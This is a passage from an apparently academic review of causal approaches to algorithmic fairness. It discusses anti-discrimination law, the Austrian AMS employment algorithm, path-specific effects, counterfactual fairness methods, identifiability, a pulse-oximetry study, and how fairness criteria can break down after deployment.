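US law also addresses such cases through the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers rules that do not mention a group but harm it disproportionately. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests, which excluded Black applicants at a higher rate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirements were related to the jobs. An employer can defend such a rule by proving business necessity, but may still lose if the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The starting presumption resembles the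 sceptic's, since the employer has to justify the path race → diploma → hiring.

The US government now wants to weaken this presumption. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. The office thinks an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and it would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. This position is closer to the benevolent viewpoint. The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not bind the courts or change the Civil Rights Act, to which Congress added the business-necessity test in 1991.

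The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that the agency has revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records. Men have more convictions than women on average, so a conviction record is a mediator between gender and hiring. Nabi and Shpitser note that some US states prohibit discrimination based on past convictions. A developer who relied on the law to decide which mediators are acceptable would have to classify conviction records differently from state to state.

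EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2006/54, which covers sex discrimination in employment, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their sex, and the law permits it only in narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

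Whether AMS could offer an objective justification therefore depends on how it constructed the care variable. AMS could try to justify a neutral rule that deducted points from every carer, but deducting them only from women looks like direct discrimination, since a man with the same obligations loses nothing. The chairman nevertheless argues in the letter that any unequal treatment would be indirect and permissible, because the law requires AMS to spend its money effectively as well as to promote equal opportunity.

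Critics disagreed. In Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*, a Cambridge law professor thinks the algorithm probably breaches the directive. In AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, another critic sees no way to justify it. Kopf replied that AMS was committed to spending half of its resources on women. But the chairman had already warned in the letter that the share might not stay at 50%, because the responsible minister had changed the targets.

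The court case over the algorithm did not resolve this dispute, because it was about data protection. The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, and a federal court ruled for AMS in September 2025 (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). By then AMS had deleted the data and the project had ended, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

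Labeling mediators as acceptable or unacceptable may not be enough for EU law. Weerts and colleagues (2023) compared fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice and found that moral assumptions often remain implicit in both. Zezulka and Genin cite their work for the claim that whether an algorithm makes an existing inequality worse is emerging as a central legal test. A label on a mediator upstream of the score cannot show whether an algorithm does this, because the inequality in employment arises downstream of it.

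If neither data nor law determines the labels, an institution can at least choose them openly. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that it publish its causal graph before deployment and mark each path as allowed or disallowed, so that it cannot quietly relabel a variable after an audit finds a problem. In their credit-scoring example, two experts independently proposed arrows and judged whether each was admissible. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With only two people and one small graph, this is weak evidence that admissibility is harder to agree on. Publishing the labels makes them easier to criticise but does not ensure that they are right.

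### Whether gender can be a cause

A more basic objection concerns the sensitive attribute itself, gender, which all the graphs so far show as a variable with arrows leading out of it. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that researchers wrongly treat race like a drug that one can give to a person while leaving everything else about them the same. She and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020).

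Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, a chess bishop's ability to move diagonally is part of what makes it a bishop, not an effect of being one. If we took that ability away, we would have a different piece. In the Austrian example, the expectation that women will look after children would be part of what it means to be a woman in that society, rather than an effect of being a woman.

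Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that we can change one mechanism without changing the others. If caring is part of the status of being a woman, we cannot change how gender affects care without also changing what "gender" refers to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that these social meanings are what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. A comparison that changes only sex may therefore remove those meanings.

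Kasirzadeh and Smart raise a related problem in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). To know what score a woman would have received as a man, we need to know what being a man would have changed about her. They doubt that such a change is usually well defined for social categories.

Nabi and Shpitser do define it, by treating gender as something nature assigns at random at conception. This has a statistical advantage, since no common cause can then influence both gender and hiring. But someone conceived as a boy would have had a different childhood, education and career, so the comparison covers a whole life and we learn little from it about how an employer reads an application.

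The objection is stronger for gender than for its mediators. Many women have no care obligations, so a particular woman's obligations can't be part of what makes her a woman. Her obligations also begin long after other people started treating her as a girl, and that treatment can be one of their causes. A defender of the objection could reply that the category includes the shared expectation that women provide care, whether or not a given woman fulfils it. That seems right, but it leaves the arrow from gender to care in place and makes it unclear which facts about a person the gender variable includes.

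Courts have faced this problem with pregnancy. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Gilbert* that a company could exclude pregnancy from its disability benefits without discriminating by sex, because the plan distinguished between pregnant and non-pregnant people. Congress overrode the decision two years later by defining sex discrimination to include discrimination based on pregnancy. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dekker* that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination.

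The Supreme Court in effect treated pregnancy as a separate variable, but Congress later made it part of the sensitive attribute. If care obligations were also part of the attribute, they would not lie between gender and the score, so labelling them as resolving would not block any path.

### Changing a proxy, or unpacking the attribute

One reply, which Kilbertus and colleagues suggest, is to intervene on a proxy for gender rather than on gender itself. In the Austrian case, the proxy could be the gender entry in the service's records. Changing that entry to "male" for the woman with care obligations in the example above removes both deductions and raises her score from 65.2% to 71.5%. Anyone with the formula can perform this test without a theory of what gender is.

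But changing the entry does not change her employment history or care obligations. If A stands for the entry, the graph has no arrow A → X and therefore no path A → X → R. The sceptic's criterion is largely about such paths. Proxies therefore rescue the requirement that changing a name or a form entry make no difference to the score, but not the wider definition of unresolved discrimination. Choosing the proxy also requires some of the social knowledge that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann emphasise, since a name signals race only to people who know who tends to have it.

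Kilbertus and colleagues cite the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson (2014) on the difficulty of intervening on race. VanderWeele and Robinson interpret the effect of race as the joint effect of several conditions, including skin colour, the parents' skin colour, cultural context and genetic background. They also suggest considering changes to more easily changed variables rather than a change of race. For example, one can ask how much of a racial disparity would remain if Black and White families had the same distribution of socioeconomic status.

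For the employment service, this would mean estimating how much the gap between women's and men's employment would shrink if better childcare reduced mothers' care obligations to the level of fathers'. The question makes sense even if nobody can intervene on gender, and a government might want to know the answer. However, a large reduction in the gap would show only that care obligations affect employment, not whether a score may take them into account.

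Reading gender as a bundle makes its effects easier to interpret, but the analyst must then decide what the bundle includes, as well as how to label the mediators. An analyst who includes the expectation of caring in gender will attribute an employer's reaction to that expectation to gender itself. Another analyst, who treats the expectation as a consequence of gender, will draw it as a mediator and can then label it as resolving. The two can reach opposite verdicts on the same employer even if they agree on what happened.

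### Which variable has to stay the same

Zezulka and Genin's claim about deployment requires the qualitative structure upstream of the prediction to stay constant. Checking this means comparing two graphs to see whether they have the same arrows between the same variables. Suppose men take on more childcare and the gap in care obligations narrows. On the usual view, the coefficient on the arrow from gender to care has shrunk and the structure has not changed. But if the expectation that women provide care is part of gender, then the variable A has itself changed, and the two graphs look identical even though their first node stands for different things.

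The employment service could contribute to such a change. Allhutter and colleagues argue that a statistical classification helps to create the groups it distinguishes. AMS handles about 1.2 million cases a year, and if its caseworkers kept seeing lower scores for mothers, they might come to regard motherhood as an obstacle to employment even where it is not. Allhutter and colleagues analysed documents and did not measure this effect.

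The comparison is easier if we decide in advance what A refers to. If A is the gender entry in the service's records, it is well defined, but the paths through employment history and care disappear, leaving little upstream that could change. If A is the sex recorded at birth, those paths remain. Changes in expectations about women then count as changes in mechanisms, which Zezulka and Genin's claim allows as long as the arrows stay the same. This reading is more useful for their claim, but it makes A a fact about a birth record and moves the social status that concerns Hu and Kohler-Hausmann into the rest of the graph.

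## Measuring and limiting the effect along chosen paths

Once the mediators have labels, the graph shows whether an objectionable path from A to R exists, but not how large its effect is. An applicant's origin may influence two employers' hiring scores through such a path, by a trivial amount at one and by enough to decide who gets the job at the other. Researchers therefore measure path-specific effects, the parts of A's influence that travel along chosen paths, and train predictors that keep these effects close to zero.

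### A score with four paths

In an invented example, an employer scores job applicants. A is 1 for people born in the country and 0 for immigrants, E is the applicant's level on a language test, and X is years of work experience. The job requires the language, so the employer treats E as a resolving variable. The noise terms average zero, and the equations are

E = 2A + N_E, X = A + 0.5E + N_X, R = 0.2A + 0.3E + 0.4X.

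Natives score two levels higher on the language test on average. Each level adds half a year of experience, and natives have one more year of experience than immigrants who speak the language equally well, perhaps because other employers prefer natives.

In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

| Path | Calculation | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
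| A → R | 0.2 | 0.2 | unresolved |
| A → X → R | 1 × 0.4 | 0.4 | unresolved |
| A → E → R | 2 × 0.3 | 0.6 | resolved by E |
| A → E → X → R | 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.4 | resolved by E |

Being a native therefore raises the score by 1.6 on average, of which 1.0 runs through language skills and 0.6 is unresolved. If the employer changes the coefficient of A in the score from 0.2 to −0.4, the unresolved part becomes −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, and the part through language skills stays at 1.0. As with the other cancellation methods, the two unresolved paths remain in the graph.

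### Nested counterfactuals

Multiplying coefficients works only for linear equations. The general definition uses the outcome the same person would have if A had one value along some paths and another value along the rest. Let M be all the mediators and M(0) the values they would take if the person were an immigrant. R(1, M(0)) is the score the person would get if the formula treated them as a native but their language skills and experience were those they would have as an immigrant. This is a nested counterfactual, because it contains one hypothetical inside another.

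The natural direct effect is the average of R(1, M(0)) minus the average of R(0), the score if A were 0 throughout. The natural indirect effect is the average of R(1) minus the average of R(1, M(0)). The two add up to the total effect. In the example, they are 0.2 and 1.4. Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, why the nesting is necessary. One can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediators constant, but in a nonlinear model one cannot isolate an indirect effect by holding anything constant.

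Nabi and Shpitser use an example from medicine to explain how R(1, M(0)) can be meaningful even though nobody is an immigrant and a native at once. Smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. Suppose smoke causes lung cancer, while nicotine affects health in other ways. A non-smoker who wears a nicotine patch then has a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) builds a theory on splitting causes into such components, which lets researchers test claims about mediation in future randomised trials. In hiring, the name on an application is one such component.

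For any set of paths, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a two-pass procedure. The first pass sets A to 0 and computes every variable in order, given the person's noise terms. The second pass sets A to 1 and computes every variable again, using the new value of a direct cause if the arrow from that cause to the variable lies on a chosen path, and the old value otherwise.

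For an applicant with N_E = 1 and N_X = 0.5, and with the two unresolved paths chosen, the first pass gives E = 1, X = 1 and R = 0.7. In the second pass, E stays at 1 because the arrow A → E lies on neither path. X rises to 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and R rises to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.3. The difference in R is 0.6, as in the table. The path-specific effect is the average of this difference over everyone.

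Outside linear models, the effects of separate paths may not add up to the total effect. Suppose a score gives one point to men who have done military service and nothing to anyone else, and that all men have served but no women have. A woman would still get nothing if the formula treated her as a man, because she has not served, or if she had served but the formula still treated her as a woman. Each path on its own therefore has no effect when we start from women's actual situation, yet every man scores one point more than every woman. Measured by the natural indirect effect, military service accounts for the whole point, but only because that effect is defined by changing the service record of someone the formula already treats as a man.

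### Forbidding every path

If we object to all paths from A to R, we get counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defines it for individuals, requiring that a person's score not change with A when everything that A does not influence stays fixed. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) describes the goal as a predictor that is not a descendant of A.

In the employer's case, the coefficient of A would have to fall to −1.4 to offset the 1.4 that reaches the score through language skills and experience. The score then equals 0.5N_E + 0.4N_X. A native at level 2 and an immigrant at level 0 with the same noise terms would get the same score. An employer who needs people to speak the language will object, which is why many researchers want to exempt some paths.

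In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) keep the individual comparison but change A only along the unfair paths. Their condition becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness when every path is unfair. It is stricter than requiring an average effect of zero.

### Repairing the data

*A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) presents an algorithm for historical records that may contain discrimination. The user names the attributes that nobody could justify using, such as a postcode in lending. The algorithm computes the effect along the direct path and the effect along all paths through an unjustified attribute. If either effect is above a limit the user has set, the algorithm changes the probability of a favourable decision given its direct causes as little as is needed to bring both effects within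 the limit. It then generates a new dataset on which the user can train any model.

They tested this on the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers often use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They set the limit at five percentage points, a figure they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. Being male raised the chance of a high income by 2.5 points directly and by 17.5 points through marital status. Repairing the data reduced these effects to 1.3 and 4.9 points. In Dutch census data on occupations, by contrast, the direct effect was 22 points and the effect through marital status was 0.1.

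Models trained on the repaired Adult data also stayed within the limit and predicted about 80.5% of cases correctly. An older method, which removes the association between gender and the other features, reduced the indirect effect in the training data to 5 points. But models trained on that data had an indirect effect of almost 17 points, so reducing the effect in the training data does not guarantee the same reduction in a model's predictions.

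Taken literally, their criterion would not classify the military-service score as discriminatory, even though only men can score. Under the criterion, a path is discriminatory only if switching gender along it would improve someone's result. Switching gender along either path alone would change nothing for a woman, and a man would lose his point.

### Fitting a fair world

Nabi and Shpitser object that repairing old records does nothing about new applicants, whose features still come from the unfair world. Their method takes the data, a causal graph, the forbidden paths and a tolerated range for the effect along those paths. It returns a "fair world", which is the distribution closest to the real one among those that keep the effect within that range. They fit the model by maximum likelihood but reject any parameters that put the effect outside the range.

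To score a new person in the fair world, they use only the features whose distribution is the same in both worlds, typically baseline features such as age. They average over the values the other features might have had in the fair world. They consider this loss of information unavoidable, since using all the information as effectively as possible leads to discrimination.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between Nabi and Shpitser's two tests. The first used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score, a commercial prediction of reoffending. Nabi and Shpitser allowed race to affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. Without a constraint, being Black instead of White multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Keeping this factor between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas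 removing race from the model reduced it to 64.0%.

In the Adult data, they forbade the direct path from gender to income and the paths through marital status. The forbidden effect multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16, and removing it reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Leaving gender out of the model did not reduce accuracy, but it did not remove the effect either. Likewise, if the employer dropped A from the score, an unresolved influence of 0.4 would still reach it through experience.

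The averaging explains much of the lost accuracy. The employer's example has no baseline features, so the rule that Nabi and Shpitser apply to the Adult data would give all natives one score and all immigrants another, however well they spoke the language. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) later avoided this by training on the old records together with those of the new applicants, whose outcomes it treats as missing data. It also rewrites the model so that the forbidden effect is a single parameter, which can be set to zero.

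### Correcting each person's record

Chiappa and Gillam leave the fitted model unchanged and correct each person's features before scoring. They first infer the person's noise terms, which capture everything about the person that the graph does not explain. They then recompute the features, setting A to a baseline value along the unfair arrows and to its real value along the others.

For a native applicant, the employer would subtract the one year of experience that comes from being a native, and leave A out of the direct term. The score becomes

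0.3E + 0.4(X − A) = −0.4A + 0.3E + 0.4X,

which is exactly the cancelled score from before. In a linear model, correcting the record and correcting the coefficient are the same operation. But the correction of individual records also works for nonlinear models, where no single coefficient would do. And it removes only A's contribution to a feature, while the 2017 constraint for proxies can cancel the feature altogether, including what is particular to the individual.

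The method depends on separating the noise from A. If the true mechanism contains an interaction that the model lacks, the missing part ends up in the inferred noise, and the corrected record still depends on A. Chiappa and Gillam therefore penalise the model during training if the inferred noise differs between men and women. On the Adult data, the corrected predictions were 81.7% accurate before they applied the penalty. After some further training, accuracy was 79.4% and the difference in noise had almost disappeared. With still more training, accuracy fell to 74%, which they say is no better than a dummy classifier. By that standard, Nabi and Shpitser's constrained model, which was 72% accurate on the same dataset, is no better than guessing the more common answer.

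Someone also has to choose the baseline. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley data so that admissions favoured men and penalised women. They found that neither sex could serve as the baseline because the bias affected both, so they averaged over the two. Their predictions were then 67.1% accurate, close to the 67.9% possible from department choice alone.

### The best predictor under a constraint

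*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) derives a formula for the most accurate predictor whose average effect along the forbidden paths is zero. The formula starts with the unconstrained prediction and adjusts each person's score according to how much that score contributes to the forbidden effect.

In the employer's example, the formula has the odd effect of deducting more from natives with poor language skills than from natives with average skills. Suppose half the applicants are natives, N_E is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the original score is the best unconstrained prediction. For squared error, the formula then adds 0.16 to every immigrant's score. It deducts 0.10 from a native at level 2, the native average, but 0.27 from a native at level 0, the immigrant average. The unresolved effect compares natives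 and immigrants at immigrants' levels of language skill, so natives with poor language skills count for more in the comparison, and lowering their scores more than other natives' satisfies the constraint with the smallest increase in squared error.

The cancelled score instead lowers every native's score by the same 0.6 and leaves immigrants' scores unchanged. Both predictors have an average unresolved effect of zero, but only the cancelled score has zero effect for each individual. A native with poor language skills could reasonably complain about the more accurate predictor.

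### When data cannot give the answer

All these methods require knowing the size of an effect, but sometimes no amount of the usual kind of data is enough to determine it. Statisticians call such an effect "not identifiable". Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out when this happens from the graph alone in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

One cause is a hidden variable that influences two mediators. Suppose sociability, U, helps applicants both to learn the language and to find work:

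E = 2A + U + N_E, X = A + 0.5E + U + N_X,

where U and N_E have the same variance. An analyst who has no record of U regresses X on A and E, and finds a coefficient of 1 for E and 0 for A. The native advantage of one year has vanished. Immigrants tend to be more sociable than natives at the same language level, because they started further behind, and their sociability has earned them an extra year of work. The analyst would conclude that only the direct 0.2 is unresolved and drop A from the score. An unresolved effect of 0.4 would remain. The total effect is still 1.6, and the analyst would get it right. Only its division among the paths is wrong.

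If R is a known formula and all its inputs are recorded, no hidden variable can influence R directly. The employer can therefore rule out confounding between a mediator and the score, but not between two mediators. Someone studying a human decision-maker can't rule out either kind. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, add that an effect can be identifiable for a whole population but not for a subgroup of it, such as applicants of a certain age.

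The other obstacle can arise without any hidden variable. Recall the applicant whose hobby of tinkering with engines led to an engineering degree. The graph contains two paths,

gender → hobby → R and gender → hobby → education → R.

The sceptic objects only to the first path. To measure its effect alone, we need to use the hobby a man would have had as a woman as the direct input to R, but his actual hobby to compute his education. Researchers call the hobby a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes his story, it has to take its value for one gender on one path and its value for the other gender on the other path.

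Two models show why this is a problem. In both, half of the men and half of the women tinker with engines, and exactly those people study engineering. The score is 1 if hobby and degree match and 0 if they don't, so everyone scores 1. In the first model, gender has no influence on anybody's hobby, so changing gender along the first path has an effect of 0. In the second, everyone would have had the opposite hobby if they had been of the other sex. Changing gender along the first path then changes the hobby but not the degree, and the score drops from 1 to 0. The two models predict the same records, and would do so even if we could assign gender at random. To tell them apart, we would have to see the same person's hobby both as a man and as a woman.

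Linear equations avoid the difficulty by assumption, since they make A shift everyone's mediator by the same amount. This is why the table could give separate values for A → E → R and A → E → X → R even though both run through E.

Zhang, Wu and Wu propose deleting arrows into the decision until the effect along the chosen paths is identifiable. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", because a predictor that is fair in the altered graph may not be fair in the real world. They prefer to measure a larger set of paths whose joint effect is identifiable, for example all paths through the hobby. But limiting the joint effect also limits the objectionable part only if the effects along these paths have the same direction, since opposite effects can cancel and make the joint effect small even when the objectionable part is large.

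### Bounds

Data may narrow an effect to a range even when they cannot determine its exact value. *PC-Fairness* (2019) derived such bounds for path-specific effects on individuals and groups. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use a more general method in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. They sample many models that have hidden common causes and fit the data, then compute the effect in each. In a simulation with 50,000 records, their 95% intervals contained the true values.

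They also applied the method to the COMPAS scores from Broward County. Their graph contains no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are zero by construction. Black defendants' chance of a score above 5 was 23 to 28 percentage points higher, and in this graph the difference comes entirely from hidden common causes. Other intervals were too wide to be of much use. The interval for the effect of sex through charges and prior convictions, for example, ran from −6 to +17 points.

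Nabi and Shpitser had reached a very different conclusion about the same scores. They estimated that being Black instead of White multiplied the odds of a high score by 2.1 along the direct path, and called their approximation of the COMPAS model severely discriminatory. They had assumed a graph with a direct arrow from race to the score and no hidden common causes of the two, while Rho and colleagues had an algorithm propose the arrows and then ruled some out themselves. The choice of graph affected the result more than any uncertainty about the numbers within it. The intervals of Rho and colleagues also depend on which hidden variables they considered plausible beforehand, and more data will not remove this dependence if the effect is not identifiable.

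An average effect can also hide how many people a path harms. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, imagine a treatment that harms half the population directly but compensates them through a mediator, and does the reverse to the other half. Nobody is worse off overall, yet each path on its own harms 50% of people. Even a randomised trial cannot measure this share, because nobody can be observed both with and without the treatment, but the paper derives the tightest possible bounds on it, which can be wide. If changing A along one path lowers the hiring rate from 60% to 55%, anywhere from 5% to 45% of applicants may lose the job because of the change. At the upper end, another 40% would gain it.

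### Pulse oximeters in intensive care

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin and tends to read too high for people with dark skin, so doctors may fail to notice that a Black patient needs help with breathing. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the difference in ventilation between Black and White patients runs through oxygen measurements.

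The researchers used records of 37,222 admissions to intensive care units across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 at a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV). Their graph has two groups of mediators. The first contains the oximeter reading, the arterial blood measurement (which is more accurate), and the gap between the two. The second, which may influence the first, contains further measurements after admission, such as laboratory values and temperature. Age, gender and earlier illnesses count as background.

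To isolate the path through the oxygen measurements, they compare Black patients' actual treatment with a hypothetical one. They keep a Black patient's other measurements, replace the oxygen measurements with those typical of otherwise similar White patients, and predict how doctors would treat a Black patient with these values. Their estimator combines models of the treatment with weights that make one group of patients resemble another. It is "doubly robust", meaning that errors in either the models or the weights have little effect on the estimate if the other is accurate. They also rescale the weights to average 1, which made the estimates much more stable in simulations.

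| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black compared with White patients | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Duration of ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

The measurements thus seem to have hardly any influence on who gets a ventilator, and more on how long patients stay on one. However, the 95% intervals in brackets are surprisingly narrow for samples of this size. The researchers computed them from 500 resamplings of the data. If the intervals describe the precision of the average over the resamplings rather than the spread among them, the real uncertainty is about 22 times as large, and all four effects could be zero.

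The estimates also don't isolate the device's error. The arterial measurement is part of the path, so a real difference in oxygen levels between Black and White patients would count towards the effect. And the study includes only patients who had an arterial blood test. Their doctors could compare the oximeter reading with an accurate measurement, so the study could miss most of the harm to patients whose doctors had only the oximeter.

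## Why statistical fairness criteria can fail after deployment

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that a predictor that satisfies separation or sufficiency in training can violate that criterion as soon as it influences decisions, even if the population stays the same.

### Only the decisions change

Each client of the employment service has two potential outcomes, Y⁰ without training and Y¹ with it. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that the outcome we observe is Y¹ for clients who get training and Y⁰ for everyone else, so one client's training doesn't affect another's prospects. They also assume that deployment doesn't change the joint distribution of the sensitive attribute, the features, the prediction and both potential outcomes. This means that the same kinds of people register and training helps them as much as before, so deployment changes only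 who gets trained.

Let W stand for everything that bears on both the decision and the outcome, whether or not the service records it. Caseworkers train a share π(W) of the people with characteristics W. The chance that Y = 1 is μ₀(W) for these people without training and μ₁(W) with it. Given W, it is as good as random who gets training, so

P(Y = 1 | W) = (1 − π(W)) μ₀(W) + π(W) μ₁(W).

Averaging this over everyone with the same A and X gives the risk that the model is trying to predict. Deployment changes π but neither μ₀ nor μ₁. The paper does not write out the resulting change in risk, but it follows by subtraction:

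change in P(Y = 1 | A, X) = average of (π_after − π_before)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where the average is over people with that A and X. If training lowers some clients' risk by ten percentage points, and the service now trains 80% of them instead of 20%, their risk falls by six points. This is a case of outcome performativity, which Mishler and Dalmasso call concept shift.

Predictive values change because they are averages of this risk. The positive predictive value for women, for example, is the average risk among women whom the model flags. Error rates change because they depend on each client's eventual outcome. Suppose the model flags a client who would have stayed unemployed, but she finds work because the service trains her. She now counts as a false positive instead of a true positive. If such changes are larger for one group than for the other, error rates that used to be equal become unequal.

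Prediction rates do not involve Y. The model still flags the same share of each group, because it applies the same formula to the same distribution of features.

### A loan that helps people buy a home

Mishler and Dalmasso illustrate this with a lender. A is the applicant's sex, D is whether the lender approves the loan, and Y is whether the applicant becomes a homeowner within a certain time. In group 0, 80% of applicants have a high income, compared with 60% in group 1. Before deployment, the lender approves 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants, regardless of sex. Without a loan, 80% of high-income and 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies the odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises the percentages to 97.6% and 81.1%.

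The score is the share of people with the applicant's income who become homeowners. For low-income applicants this is

0.7 × 0.300 + 0.3 × 0.811 = 0.453,

and for high-income applicants it is 0.940. With a cut-off at one half, the prediction is therefore negative for everyone with a low income and positive for everyone else. Sufficiency holds, because people with the same income have the same chance in both groups.

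Suppose that loan officers see the scores and decide to help applicants in the poorer group who would otherwise be unlikely to buy a home. They raise the approval rate for low-income applicants in group 1 from 30% to 90% and change nothing else. The paper plots the effect of such increases, and the figures below follow from its parameters. The negative predictive value is the share of people predicted not to become homeowners who do not become homeowners.

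| Low-income applicants | Approved | Become homeowners | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups, before | 30% | 45.3% | 0.547 |
| Group 0, after | 30% | 45.3% | 0.547 |
| Group 1, after | 90% | 76.0% | 0.240 |

The predictor now violates sufficiency, and its accuracy in group 1 has fallen from 78% to 66%. But home ownership in group 1 has risen from 75% to 87%, compared with 84% in group 0. The predictor became unfair by this criterion because the loan officers used it to help people with poor predicted outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso call this effect perverse because predictors are meant to influence decisions, yet the more they do so, the more their fairness can deteriorate.

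The example for separation uses a score based on a feature unrelated to income, sex or home ownership. The score is positive for a random 31% of applicants, so its error rates are the same in both groups. If the lender then approves everyone in group 1 with a positive score, the false positive rate in that group falls from 31% to 14% and the false negative rate from 69% to 65%, while nothing changes in group 0. The score was random, but it now predicts home ownership in group 1 because the lender used it to approve applicants.

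### Failure is likely but not necessary

Mishler and Dalmasso prove that predictive values and error rates may change after deployment, and that a fair predictor becomes unfair if they change differently for the two groups. Zezulka and Genin cite the paper for a stronger claim than it proves, that satisfying sufficiency or separation at training "necessitates" a violation after deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues summarise the result more accurately, writing that a fair model "can become unfair".

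Sufficiency can still hold after deployment, as a small change to the loan example shows. If the lender raises approval to 90% for low-income applicants in both groups, the negative predictive value falls to 0.240 in both. In general, sufficiency still holds if, among people with the same score, the average of (π_after − π_before)(μ₁ − μ₀) is the same in each group. This equality must hold exactly at every score, so sufficiency normally fails unless there is a special reason to expect the equality. In the example, it holds because applicants with the same score have the same income, and nothing else affects the average.

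Treating the groups alike does not always preserve separation. If the lender approves everyone with a positive random score, regardless of sex, the false negative rate becomes 66.7% in group 0 and 64.7% in group 1. The gap is small, but separation no longer holds because the groups differ in income and so benefit differently from the same policy.

Calibration is harder to preserve than sufficiency. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) study a medical model with a single yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if treatment changes for no one, or only for patients on whom it has no effect. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment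 decisions. In the loan example with equal approval rates, sufficiency survives a policy with large effects, but calibration does not, because low-income applicants still have a score of 0.453 while 76% of them become homeowners.

When people change their behavior in response to a prediction system, deploying it may remove the difference in outcome rates between groups that makes separation and sufficiency conflict. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who decide whether to comply with a rule based on what they stand to gain or lose from the classification. In their model, an institution can satisfy both criteria by adjusting the rewards or penalties until both groups comply at the same rate. But the same classification may then carry a larger fine or a smaller benefit in one group than in the other.

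Deployment can also change how fairness affects a lender. In the model of repeated lending in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), giving more weight to fairness can leave the lender better off after deployment, even though it appeared to make the lender worse off on the old data. Borrowers may not benefit, because if the lender's loss depends on accuracy, it can also fall when applicants become less creditworthy and easier to classify.

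### Replacing the outcome with a potential outcome

Under Mishler and Dalmasso's assumptions, demographic parity still holds after deployment because it involves only the protected attribute A and the prediction R. According to Zezulka and Genin, Berk and colleagues recommend it for this reason over criteria that involve the outcome.

The alternative is to keep separation and sufficiency but replace Y with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have without the intervention. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, define these versions:

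- counterfactual separation: R ⊥ A | Y⁰
- counterfactual sufficiency: Y⁰ ⊥ A | R

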